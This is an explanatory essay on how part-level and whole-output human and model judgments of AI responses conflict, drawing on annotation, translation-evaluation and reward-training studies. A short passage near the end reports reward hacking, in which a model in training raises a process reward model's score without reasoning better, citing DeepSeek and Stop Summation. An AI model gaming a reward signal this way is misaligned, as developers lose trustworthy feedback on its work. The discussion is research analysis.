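Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every move until it reaches a goal four moves away. In one clip it takes two moves toward the goal, and in another it takes two moves away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a model based on partial return predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, and the second has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. If the Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference in regret instead of the difference in reward, the first clip has a 98% chance of being preferred.

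The measures can also rank two clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds toward a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car loses points for hitting something during its clip, but most people would probably prefer its driving.

Knox and colleagues tested the idea by teaching people recruited online to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The participants then compared pairs of short clips. After the team removed people who had misunderstood the task, 50 participants and 1,812 preferences remained. Predicting an even split for every pair gave an average loss of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses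 mean that the typical probability assigned to a participant's actual choice was about 50%, 54% and 57%, respectively. Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but neither model predicted them well. The participants had just learned to maximize the van's earnings, which may have encouraged them to think ahead, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that training can influence which kind of preference people express.

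Two complete responses to the same prompt start from the same place and nothing follows either of them, so ranking them by regret gives the same result as ranking them by total reward. The choice between the two models matters when people judge unfinished work, such as the first few steps of a proof.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people judge partial reasoning by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with what the writer could have done instead. Two annotators could then disagree about the same opening steps if one expects the writer to finish the argument and the other expects the writer to get stuck. The paper's training method, RePO, adds a term to the DPO score that depends on how the rest of the response unfolds. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, RePO had a 55.1% win rate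 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 32.9% for DPO.

This shows that regret can be a useful training objective, but it is weak evidence about how people judge. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses on AlpacaEval 2, and in the math experiments the preferred solutions were those with correct answers. KTO, a method based on a different theory of human choice, also came close to RePO and beat it on some tests. The direct evidence that people judge segments by regret still comes mostly from the delivery van task.

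### Majorities can contradict each other

When several annotators vote, their votes on the parts can conflict with their votes on the whole, even if each annotator is consistent. Suppose three annotators check a response with two claims, and each accepts the response only if both claims are accurate. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) describes an automated claim checker that uses the same rule.

| | Claim 1 accurate? | Claim 2 accurate? | Whole response accurate? |
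|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each claim, but a majority also rejects the response made up of those claims. Legal scholars call this the *doctrinal paradox*, because they first noticed it in courts. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Two judges find that there was a valid contract and two find that the defendant's conduct breached it, but only one judge believes both, so the other two find the defendant not liable.

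If accuracy is a matter of fact, some of the annotators in the table are wrong about a claim. But the same votes can arise over matters of taste. Suppose the columns ask whether a new response is clearer than the old one and whether it is friendlier, and each annotator prefers the new response only if they find it both. Most annotators find the new response clearer and most find it friendlier, but most prefer the old one, a reversal in which nobody is mistaken.

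Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved a theorem about groups of two or more people who make yes-or-no judgments on at least two separate claims, the statement that both are true, and the denial of that statement. The theorem assumes that each person takes a position on every statement, never accepts both a statement and its denial, and accepts whatever follows logically from their other judgments. Under these assumptions, no procedure can guarantee that the group's judgments will have these properties while meeting three conditions. The procedure must work for every possible combination of individual judgments (*universal domain*). It must give the same result if two people swap their judgments (*anonymity*). The group's judgment on each statement must depend only on people's judgments of that statement, in the same way for every statement (*systematicity*).

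Each way of avoiding the paradox requires giving something up. A team can vote only on the claims and deduce the verdict on the response, which abandons systematicity, or let a senior annotator decide, which abandons anonymity. The paradox also disappears if the annotators differ only in strictness, so that a stricter annotator rejects everything a more lenient one rejects. With an odd number of annotators, the majority verdict then always matches the verdict of the annotator with the middle level of strictness. Annotators 2 and 3 in the table don't fit this pattern, because each rejects a claim that the other accepts.

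Numerical scores fall outside the theorem, but they can produce a similar conflict. Suppose one annotator scores two steps 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. Multiplying each annotator's scores and then averaging the products gives 0, while averaging the scores for each step and then multiplying the averages gives 0.25. If both stages use the mean, the order makes no difference.

### When the disagreement is an error

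Many disagreements have a simpler explanation, which is that a judge got something wrong. Part-level judging gives a judge many chances to do so. If a checker has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step, and its errors are independent, the chance that a flawless response with 20 steps gets at least one false flag is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A rule that rejects any response with a flagged step would therefore reject 64% of flawless 20-step responses, but only 23% of flawless five-step responses. A false flag affects the mean less, since one false zero among 20 otherwise perfect scores lowers it only to 0.95. But a real error that ruins the solution can lower the mean just as little.

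Real checkers vary widely in how often they wrongly flag flawless solutions. Zhang and colleagues' ProcessBench results imply that their own 7-billion-parameter PRM did so for 3.6% of flawless solutions on GSM8K and 17.0% on Omni-MATH. Skywork-PRM-7B, an older model of similar size, wrongly flagged 68.1% of flawless solutions on OlympiadBench. Even a rate of 17.0% requires few errors per step. If errors are independent, a checker with that rate on 20-step solutions wrongly flags only 0.9% of steps.

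However, errors are rarely independent. A checker that mistakes a certain notation for an error will flag it every time. In the extreme case, where the checker flags either every step of a response or none, only 5% of flawless responses get a false flag, and each of those gets 20. In a milder case, where the false-flag rate is 32% per step for a tenth of responses and 2% for the rest, the average is still 5%, but about 40% of flawless responses get at least one false flag. Correlated errors therefore affect fewer responses than independent errors would, but they are harder to remove. Running the same checker again will cancel out random errors, but it will still flag the notation, and responses that use it will keep losing.

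To tell a real conflict from noise, we can estimate how much disagreement noise alone would produce. If two judges measure the same thing, each picks the better response 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 18% of pairs. A reversal rate of 18% would then be no evidence of a real conflict. Human preferences can be even noisier, since people often change their minds when they see the same pair again.

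Changing one thing at a time also helps. If the part scores stay fixed and a different aggregation rule changes the winner, the rule is responsible. Zheng's deletion experiment used another kind of control, comparing the removal of a necessary step with the removal of an unnecessary one. If both edits change a score equally, the score probably doesn't measure whether the argument holds together.

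The best test of an individual case is for new judges to assess the parts without seeing the overall verdict, and the whole without seeing the part labels. The conflict is probably real if they confirm both original judgments, and a judgment they don't confirm was probably a mistake. Fox and colleagues ran a small check of this kind on ten notes where their fact-by-fact method and the best whole-note judge had reached opposite conclusions. A physician on the team, who did not know which method had produced which conclusion, sided with the fact-by-fact method all ten times. If the physician had been equally likely to side with either method, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 500 tries. The whole-note judge had missed something in those ten cases, which an observer could not have known from the conflicting verdicts alone.

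## Which judgment better reflects what people want?

Even when new judges confirm both the part-level and the whole-output judgment, a developer still has to decide which to follow. Researchers need a standard for testing which is closer to what people want, and the choice of standard can determine the answer. *ExecRubrics* (2026), a paper on grading long answers, defines an effective rubric as one that gives the higher score to the preferred response. By this definition, a rubric is wrong whenever it disagrees with the overall preference, even if the annotator missed an error in the preferred response. If the standard is instead a list of errors marked by experts, the overall preference is wrong in that case.

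### Preference and intent

"What people want" can also mean two things. A person's *preference* is the choice they make after reading two responses, often within a few minutes and without looking anything up. Their *intent* is what they wanted the response to do for them. One definition of intent is the choice they would make if they knew everything about the responses that matters for their purpose.

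Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge and prefers a confident answer of two weeks to a hesitant answer of a few days. Their preference conflicts with their intent, because they want to avoid food poisoning and would change their mind if they knew the facts. But if someone prefers a rhyming birthday message with a spelling mistake to a flawless but dull one, and still prefers it after noticing the mistake, their preference matches their intent.

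An error in the preferred response is not enough to show that the preference was wrong. We also need to know whether the person noticed the error and whether they would mind it. The evidence supports using careful part-level checks for factual errors, which readers often miss. There is less evidence that overall judgments capture qualities that lists of criteria leave out, partly because overall judgments also reward length and confidence.

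Many of the studies below ask people to judge a response on criteria, such as factual correctness, rather than to judge pieces of it, such as sentences. The same question applies to criteria, because anyone judging the whole response has to combine them.

### Factual errors and confident writing

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo measured which errors lower people's overall ratings. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to explanations, some written by people and the rest by four language models. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error, including factual mistakes, self-contradiction, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

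The team then fitted a regression that predicts the overall rating from the error marks. It gives each type of error a weight that estimates how far the rating falls when that error is present. Refusals had the largest weight. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller ones. Four types of error had no measurable effect, but each occurred in less than 1% of the texts, so the data can't show how much people mind them.

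The small weight for factual errors could mean that people don't mind them or don't notice them. A second experiment suggests they often don't notice. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write in different styles, such as cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the errors again, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves. The table shows the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

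| Style | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers got the order of the styles backwards, finding the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, which had the most. The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style, so their error rates are rough, and they acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. Still, the crowdworkers seem to have missed about nine in ten of the factual errors in authoritative responses.

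This result counts against part-level judgments as well as overall ones, because the crowdworkers were asked specifically about factual accuracy and told to look facts up, yet a confident tone still swayed them. The result also makes the regression harder to interpret. If many texts marked as accurate contain errors, the measured effect of factual errors shrinks, so people may care more about the errors they notice than the small weight suggests.

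As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such a response is irrelevant, but should be no more likely to contain false statements or contradict itself. The crowdworkers still marked it down for both. The team suspects that crowdworkers quickly decide whether a response is good or bad, and that this opinion then influences their answers about each type of error.

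Part-level judgments also influence overall ones. When annotators checked for the ten errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed the error marks more closely than those of annotators who had not done the checks. Looking for errors first, perhaps with the help of a model-written critique, may therefore bring a preference closer to what people want, but it may also make annotators give too much weight to the listed errors.

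Hosking and colleagues conclude that a pleasing response is not always a useful one. In their data, ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, although this doesn't show which causes the other. Annotators can also favor other surface features, such as slow motion when comparing generated videos.

### Expert error marks in translation

Translation researchers commonly use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) to turn error marks into a score. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators highlighted the errors in each segment, usually a sentence, and labeled their severity. A minor error adds 1 point, or 0.1 if it is a punctuation error, and a major error adds 5. A segment too garbled to analyze gets 25. A translation with one major error and two minor non-punctuation errors scores 7, and lower scores are better.

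These weights are a convention. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping the rankings stable and telling systems apart. They did not ask readers how many awkward phrases are as bad as one mistranslation.

Freitag and colleagues rescored translations from the 2020 edition of WMT, an annual comparison of translation systems. The official scores were overall ratings from 0 to 100. Crowdworkers rated the translations into English, and a mix of researchers and translators rated those into German. The team also collected overall ratings from 0 to 6 from crowdworkers and professionals. The table shows where each method ranked two human translations among the machine systems and other human translations.

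| Judges and method | Human paraphrase in German | Human translation in English |
|---|---|---|
| Official overall ratings | 10th of 10 | 9th of 9 |
| Crowdworkers' overall ratings | 5th of 10 | 7th of 10 |
| Professionals' overall ratings | 3rd of 10 | 2nd of 10 |
| Professionals' error marks | 3rd of 10 | 2nd of 10 |

The German text was a reference translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could. Crowdworkers tend to prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source, and this may be why they ranked the German text below some machine systems. Under error marking, every human translation beat every machine system.

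Most of this change in the ranking seems to come from who did the judging rather than from the part-level method, because professionals who gave only an overall rating also put every human translation first.

The method mattered more for individual segments, where the professionals' overall ratings and error marks had a rank correlation of about 0.5. Ignoring ties, this means the two methods put about three in four pairs of segments in the same order. Different professionals did each task, so differences between raters explain some of the disagreement.

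Freitag and colleagues treat the error marks as a "platinum standard", so an overall rating can match them but never beat them. The human translations are a partial outside check, because we would expect professional translators to have done better than the machine systems of 2020. The professional raters' overall ratings did as well on that check as their error marks.

### The same translators, three formats

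Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, removed the difference between judges by having the same professional translators use three formats:

- **Single error marking**: the translator sees one translation at a time and marks its errors using MQM.
- **Side-by-side error marking**: the translator sees two translations of the same text and marks the errors in both.
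- **Overall ranking**: the translator sees two translations and says which is better, or much better, or that they are about the same, without marking errors.

The texts were news articles translated from Chinese to English and from English to German. For each language pair, the team chose five pairs of translation systems of similar quality, which made the comparisons harder. Three translators judged every segment in every format, and the average of their scores decided which translation won. After the team removed one translator who had marked far more errors than the others, there were 1,100 comparisons for Chinese to English and 520 for English to German.

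To measure how often two formats agree, Song and colleagues used

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{C + T_{\text{both}}}{C + D + T_1 + T_2 + T_{\text{both}}}$$

Here *C* is the number of comparisons where both formats produce the same winner, and *D* is the number where they produce opposite winners. *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers tied in only one format, and *T*both is the number tied in both. A tie in one format and a winner in the other therefore counts as a full disagreement.

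Suppose two formats pick the same winner in 55 of 100 comparisons, pick opposite winners in 12, and both produce a tie in 8. In the other 25, only one format produces a tie. The formats agree in 63% of all comparisons, but when both pick a winner, they pick the same one 82% of the time.

| Formats compared | What changes | Chinese to English | English to German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single and side-by-side error marking | Presentation | 0.623 | 0.646 | 0.635 |
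| Side-by-side error marking and overall ranking | Parts or whole | 0.626 | 0.629 | 0.628 |
| Single error marking and overall ranking | Both | 0.568 | 0.540 | 0.554 |

Having translators rank two translations overall instead of marking errors in both changed the results about as much as having them mark errors in two translations side by side instead of one at a time. Agreement was clearly lower only when both the task and the presentation changed. Many studies change both, because they compare part-level scores for single responses with overall preferences between pairs. The disagreements they attribute to part-level scoring may therefore come from how the responses were shown.

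Presentation matters because translators are inconsistent when they see one translation at a time. Two translations of a sentence often share an error, and if a translator marks it in only one, that translation loses points for a mistake both contain. When translators marked an error in wording that two Chinese-to-English translations shared, they marked it the same way in both 26.8% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 67.5% of the time when they saw them side by side. For English-to-German translations, the figures were 45.1% and 78.7%.

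These stray marks also break ties. Single error marking produced ties in about 7% of comparisons in each language pair. Side-by-side error marking produced ties in 16.5% of comparisons for Chinese to English and 11.5% for English to German, and overall ranking produced ties in 18.5% and 16.2%. Some of the winners under single error marking were probably no better than the translations they beat.

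The tie rates also put limits on how many comparisons were reversals, with opposite winners in the two formats. The low end of each range below assumes that no comparison was a tie in both formats, and the high end assumes that the ties overlapped as much as possible.

| Formats compared | Reversals, Chinese to English | Reversals, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Single and side-by-side error marking | 14% to 29% | 17% to 31% |
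| Side-by-side error marking and overall ranking | 2% to 35% | 9% to 32% |
| Single error marking and overall ranking | 17% to 32% | 23% to 37% |

Single error marking and overall ranking picked opposite winners at least 17% of the time. But the two error-marking formats also disagreed with each other on the winner at least 14% of the time, with the same translators and scoring rules. A large share of the apparent conflict between part-level and whole-output judgments could therefore be ordinary inconsistency.

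Translators who used the same format often disagreed with one another as well. Their agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was highest for side-by-side error marking in both language pairs. Song and colleagues think that marking errors makes the decision clearer, while an overall ranking requires translators to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once.

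The formats agreed much more about which system was better overall. All three gave the same winner for nine of the ten system pairs. In the other pair, both error-marking formats favored one German system, while overall ranking favored the other by a margin that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.258). Averaging over a hundred or more segments cancels much of the noise in individual judgments. A team choosing between two translation systems could therefore use any of the formats, and overall ranking costs about a third less than single error marking. Training on preference pairs is different, because each pair's label affects the model.

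The single error marks date from 2023 and the other judgments from 2024, so some of the difference may come from changes in how the translators worked. The study also measures only whether the formats agree, not which one is right. However, the team reviewed 50 segments from one Chinese-to-English system and found that single error marking had missed many of the accuracy errors that translators marked side by side, which is a hint in favor of side-by-side marking.

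### Two overall judgments can conflict too

Overall judgments also depend on how people give them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate single responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, on a scale of 1 to 7. Another group saw the responses in pairs and chose the better one. For 500 pairs, the researchers compared the direct choices with those implied by the ratings.

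The ratings and the choices conflicted in about 59% of comparisons. Most of these conflicts involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of all comparisons, or about a third of those where both produced a winner. Both formats covered whole responses, so part-level judgment cannot explain these conflicts.

Bansal and colleagues then showed that an evaluation can favor models trained on a similar kind of feedback. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate thousands of responses and also compare them in pairs, then trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 responses to new prompts, and people compared its picks with responses from a reference model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate of Alpaca's ordinary responses.

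| Reward model trained on | Improvement when people chose between pairs | Improvement when people rated single responses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Each reward model did better than the other when people judged in the format it was trained on. The second difference is too small to mean much on its own, but a team that saw only the first column would conclude that pairwise choices are clearly better for training.

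### When overall ratings predict better

A study of generated images seems to support whole-output judgments. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) used about 5,000 images, each with nine human ratings of satisfaction from 1 to 4. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly from the image and prompt. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or contained the objects in the prompt, and then combined these into an overall score.

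The direct model was better at predicting people's ratings of new images. Both kinds of model learned from the overall ratings, but the fine-grained models had to base their scores on a fixed list of attributes, so their scores could not reflect any other reason people liked an image.

Collins and colleagues give four possible explanations. The average ratings combined opinions about different uses, such as a T-shirt or a slide, and may be a poor target. AI models supplied the attribute labels, which may not match what people see. The simple weighted sum that combined the attributes may be too crude. Or the attributes may add nothing useful to an overall rating. Because no person labeled the attributes, the study is weak evidence about human part-level judgments.

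The advantage also disappeared when people compared images chosen by the direct model with images chosen by a fine-grained one. They preferred the direct model's image 25.6% of the time and the fine-grained model's 24.9% of the time, and were unsure in the other 49.5%.

In a second experiment, the team replaced human ratings with an artificial rule that labeled an image good or bad based on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A fine-grained model that used those three attributes now beat the direct model. Adding more attributes helped little, and using only irrelevant ones made the model much worse. Fine-grained judgments can therefore improve predictions if developers know which attributes matter, but developers have to guess which ones matter to real people.

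### Yardsticks that favor neither side

A neutral standard for comparing the two kinds of judgment can't depend on either one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that most open-ended work has no such standard, because a rubric and an overall preference define quality differently. They describe three substitutes that researchers have used.

One substitute for knowing people's intent is agreement among judges, but judges can agree for bad reasons. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers could have agreed perfectly by all mistaking confidence for accuracy. Another substitute is an outside measure of success, such as whether an answer is correct. This comes closest to intent when it measures what the person wanted to do. For example, some earlier researchers judged translations by whether readers could answer questions about the text. Yang and colleagues reject using who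 wins the case to measure legal work, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts.

The third substitute is to create responses whose relative quality is known in advance. This is fair only if the differences between them don't favor one kind of judge. Planted factual errors favor a judge who checks each claim, while shuffled events favor one who reads the whole summary, so a fair test would need both.

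Researchers could also test intent directly by having people choose between two responses, use both for their actual purpose, learn about any verified errors, and then choose again. If people changed their minds, their first preference was a poor guide to their intent.

Yang and colleagues took the third approach. They had Claude Opus 4.6 do 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause to favor a client, at three levels of quality. The instructions asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six criteria, including precision, completeness and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored three outputs with a rubric written by legal experts or chose the better output in each pair. Fifty-one lawyers took part.

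The lawyers' overall choices favored the output intended to be better 66.9% of the time, and their rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The gap widened when all the judgments for each task were combined, with an average rank correlation with the intended order of 0.908 for overall choices and 0.150 for rubrics. Overall choices were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, compared with 4.7 for a rubric score. The rubrics often failed to separate the outputs, since about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

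However, the better outputs were usually longer. The team made new versions of the weaker outputs to reverse which output in each pair was longer, and asked lawyers to judge 300 of these pairs. They estimated that about 66% of the advantage over guessing was associated with length. If that share applies to the whole study, removing it would lower 66.9% to about 56%, close to the result for rubrics. This correction may be too large, because a legal analysis that covers more issues is often both longer and better.

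The design may have helped the overall choices in other ways. The lawyers saw outputs side by side when choosing but scored them one at a time with the rubric, and Song and colleagues' results suggest that difference alone can matter. The team had used pairwise comparisons by GPT-5.4 to confirm that the three levels were distinguishable, while the experts had written the rubrics for other purposes. The results therefore show that these rubrics missed something, but they don't show that every list of criteria would.

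*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, mentions a test on US exams in which an automated judge that compared two answers using a rubric did as well as one that scored each answer with the same rubric. The review found no tests of judges that compare answers and give a reason for each criterion. Such judges would combine the speed of a comparison with some of the detail of a rubric.

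### Model judges with and without checklists

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, so it also matters which kind of judgment models make well. Yang and colleagues repeated their comparison with eight models, and all of them did better with overall choices than with rubrics. With GPT-5.4, part of the gap came from how the rubric combined points. Better outputs earned more points for meeting criteria but also lost more in deductions, and ignoring the deductions greatly improved the rubric's results.

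Choosing between two responses is different from giving one response an overall score. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), model judges scored the same response ten times, and even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time.

Model judges agree with experts more often on narrower questions if those questions have fairly objective answers. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the best model judge agreed with the majority of three experts on 75.3% of overall preferences. Across three model judges, agreement was 78% to 84% on which response better addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% on which was more clearly executed.

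In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested eight model judges with and without checklists. GPT-4o wrote the checklists, which were yes-or-no questions about the particular task. The judges answered these before giving an overall verdict, so the checklist informed that verdict without replacing it.

Six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist when comparing 885 pairs of responses. Checklists were less useful when the judges scored 250 single responses. No method of writing them was consistently best, and applying them only where a judge's repeated scores varied produced no significant improvement. The human labels may explain part of this difference. Annotators agreed on more than 90% of the pairs, but their scores for single responses correlated at only 0.35 to 0.52, so even a perfect judge would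 have struggled to match them.

Rubrics do not reliably stop model judges from rewarding style. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges with a rubric did not favor longer answers or answers from their own model. But *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) found that rubric-based judges became less accurate when the worse response was longer or had more formatting. The results probably differ because of what the rubrics contained. In *Rubrics on Trial*, models wrote a rubric for each request, and such rubrics can include unnecessary style requirements that the judges then enforce.

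Model judges can also miss legitimate differences between people. *SoK* describes a study of Thai bar exam answers in which examiners disagreed on a point that the grading rules did not cover. Both the majority's and the minority's readings were defensible, but 22 of 26 model judges gave scores in or near the range of the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's. Matching the majority is a reasonable goal for an exam, but someone who asks a model for help may belong to the minority.

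Furuhashi and colleagues also looked at individual checklist items that made a judge agree less with human scores. On inspection, over 85% of these items seemed usable, and 77% of the usable ones matched criteria that people had written for the same tasks. Some of the matching items may be poor questions that people also happen to ask. Others may lower agreement because the human scores don't reflect what people wanted. Someone might ask for a 250-word letter, then give a high score to one of 400 words because they didn't count. A checklist item about length would then make the judge agree less with that score, even though the person asked for that length.

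## What happens when the whole-output judgment decides?

A developer can settle any conflict in favor of the whole-output judgment by giving every part of a response the same credit or blame as the whole. This can work even though winning responses often contain useless or false steps and losing ones often contain good steps. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model called R1-Zero with little more than an answer checker and a reward for correct formatting. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

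### Why misplaced credit can average out

Suppose a model attempts a math problem 1,000 times and succeeds half the time. Under GRPO with an answer checker, every step in a correct solution gets an advantage of 1, and every step in a wrong one gets −1.

| Step | Correct solutions containing it | Wrong solutions containing it | Net credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a useful substitution | 300 | 200 | +100 |
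| Restates the problem | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Drops a minus sign | 20 | 80 | −60 |

Training wrongly rewards the dropped minus sign in 20 solutions, perhaps because a second slip canceled it, but penalizes it in 80 others, so it becomes rarer. The useful substitution becomes more common because it appears more often in winning solutions, and nobody has to judge individual steps.

This works only with many samples. If four solutions in a small group restate the problem, the chance that all four are correct and the restatement gets full credit is 1 in 16. The average credit of a useless step typically differs from zero by about 0.5 over four solutions, 0.1 over 100 and 0.01 over 10,000. DeepSeek sampled only 16 solutions per question, but each update used 32 questions and training ran for 10,400 updates, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions.

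The solutions also need to come from a recent version of the model. DeepSeek had the model write new ones after every 16 updates, so a bad habit that became more common would soon appear in more failed solutions and lose credit.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned a version of this argument into a theorem about complete chains of reasoning. Let α be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, *s* the chance that a sound solution reaches the right answer, and ε the chance that a flawed one does. The average reward is μ = α*s* + (1 − α)ε. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages in a large group are

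$$\text{sound: } \frac{s-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-\alpha)(s-\varepsilon)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{\varepsilon-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-\alpha(s-\varepsilon)}{\sigma}$$

If *s* is greater than ε, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and flawed reasoning a negative one. For example, suppose 40% of solutions are sound, and sound ones succeed 90% of the time and flawed ones 20%. Sound solutions then have an average advantage of about 0.84 and flawed ones about −0.56.

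Wen and colleagues acknowledge that *s* might not be greater than ε. A model might have memorized a formula that happens to give the right answer 60% of the time, while its sound derivations are long and succeed only 30% of the time. The signs then flip, and training reinforces the unsound method.

The theorem also covers only the average over all flawed solutions, so training can still reinforce some shortcuts. It reinforces a particular shortcut whenever that shortcut succeeds more often than the model's average attempt. In the example above, the average success rate is 48%, so training would at first reinforce a shortcut that works 70% of the time. It would discourage the shortcut only after the average passed 70%, which requires the model to find an approach that works more often.

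Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B using an open recipe similar to GRPO, and had a smaller DeepSeek model judge the reasoning behind its correct answers. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose slowly from the earliest training steps. After 180 steps, the model got most of the easier training questions right almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. Checking answers can do little to fix these flaws, because GRPO provides no training signal on a question when every attempt is correct.

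### Why fixed preference pairs offer less protection

DPO usually trains on responses written before training begins. Suppose a harmless phrase appears in one response of each of four pairs. There is a 1 in 16 chance that the preferred response contains it all four times, so if a dataset has 1,000 such phrases, about 62 will look like reasons for winning. Training on the same data again repeats these coincidences, whereas sampling new responses would soon produce losing responses with the same phrases.

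Large datasets still provide some protection, since common features appear on both sides of many pairs. It is weakest for specific details, such as a false claim about one person that appears in a single preferred response. Fixed pairs also can't correct a mistake that the model starts making only during training, because none of them contain it. Developers can recover some of the protection by regularly collecting new pairs from the current model.

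However, fresh samples help only if the judge's mistakes are random. If people consistently prefer confident answers, including false ones, confident false claims appear more often in winning responses, and more samples will reinforce those claims more reliably.

### DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding process rewards

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gives three reasons for not using them:

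- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labeling is too slow to scale up.
- A PRM that is itself a trained model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the model in training learns to raise the PRM's score without reasoning better. Retraining the PRM to prevent this costs computing power and complicates the process.

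DeepSeek acknowledges that process reward models are good at picking the best of several finished responses and at guiding a search. But in its large-scale reinforcement learning experiments, their benefits were small compared with the extra computation they required.

Reward hacking is a problem with learned judges in general. DeepSeek also avoided learned outcome reward models for reasoning tasks because they were open to it. Part of its argument therefore favors reliable checkers over learned judges, whether those judges score parts or whole outputs.

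"Inevitably" may also be too strong. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that training on the sum of a PRM's step scores collapsed almost immediately, while a method based on the minimum score was much more stable. This suggests that the damage depends partly on the aggregation rule. Adding 10% verifiable rewards reduced reward hacking further and produced the best model in the experiments.

Letting the result decide also left R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read and sometimes in a mix of English and Chinese, because an answer checker doesn't penalize either problem. When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. This language reward is part-level, though much simpler than a process reward model (PRM).

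### Is outcome feedback enough in theory?

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that learning from outcomes can be almost as efficient as learning from step rewards. Their method infers step rewards from totals. If steps A and B together earn 5 points, A and C earn 4, and B and C earn 3, then A must be worth 3, B 2 and C 1. The method finds the step rewards that best fit the totals in half of the data, uses them to fill in step rewards for the other half, and passes the result to an algorithm that learns from step rewards.

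Ignoring a constant factor, the error in estimating a new model's average total reward is at most

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \cdot \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here *H* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of responses in the data, |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. *C* measures how well the data cover what the new model does. It is the largest ratio of how often the new model takes a given step in a given situation to how often the model that wrote the data took that step there. Quadrupling *n* halves the bound.

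The result assumes that the outcome reward is the sum of the step rewards, that the true step rewards are among the candidates, and that the data are a fixed set of independent responses from one model. It is useful only if *C* is not too large.

Coverage is a serious problem for language models. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each. The old model chose at random, and the new one always takes the first option. If a situation is just the step number, *C* is only 2. But a language model's situation includes everything it has written so far, so by the last step *C* is 2²⁰, or about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each token is a step, *C* becomes essentially the ratio for complete responses. Guarantees for learning from step rewards depend on the same ratio, so outcome feedback isn't at a disadvantage, but both kinds of guarantee are weak.

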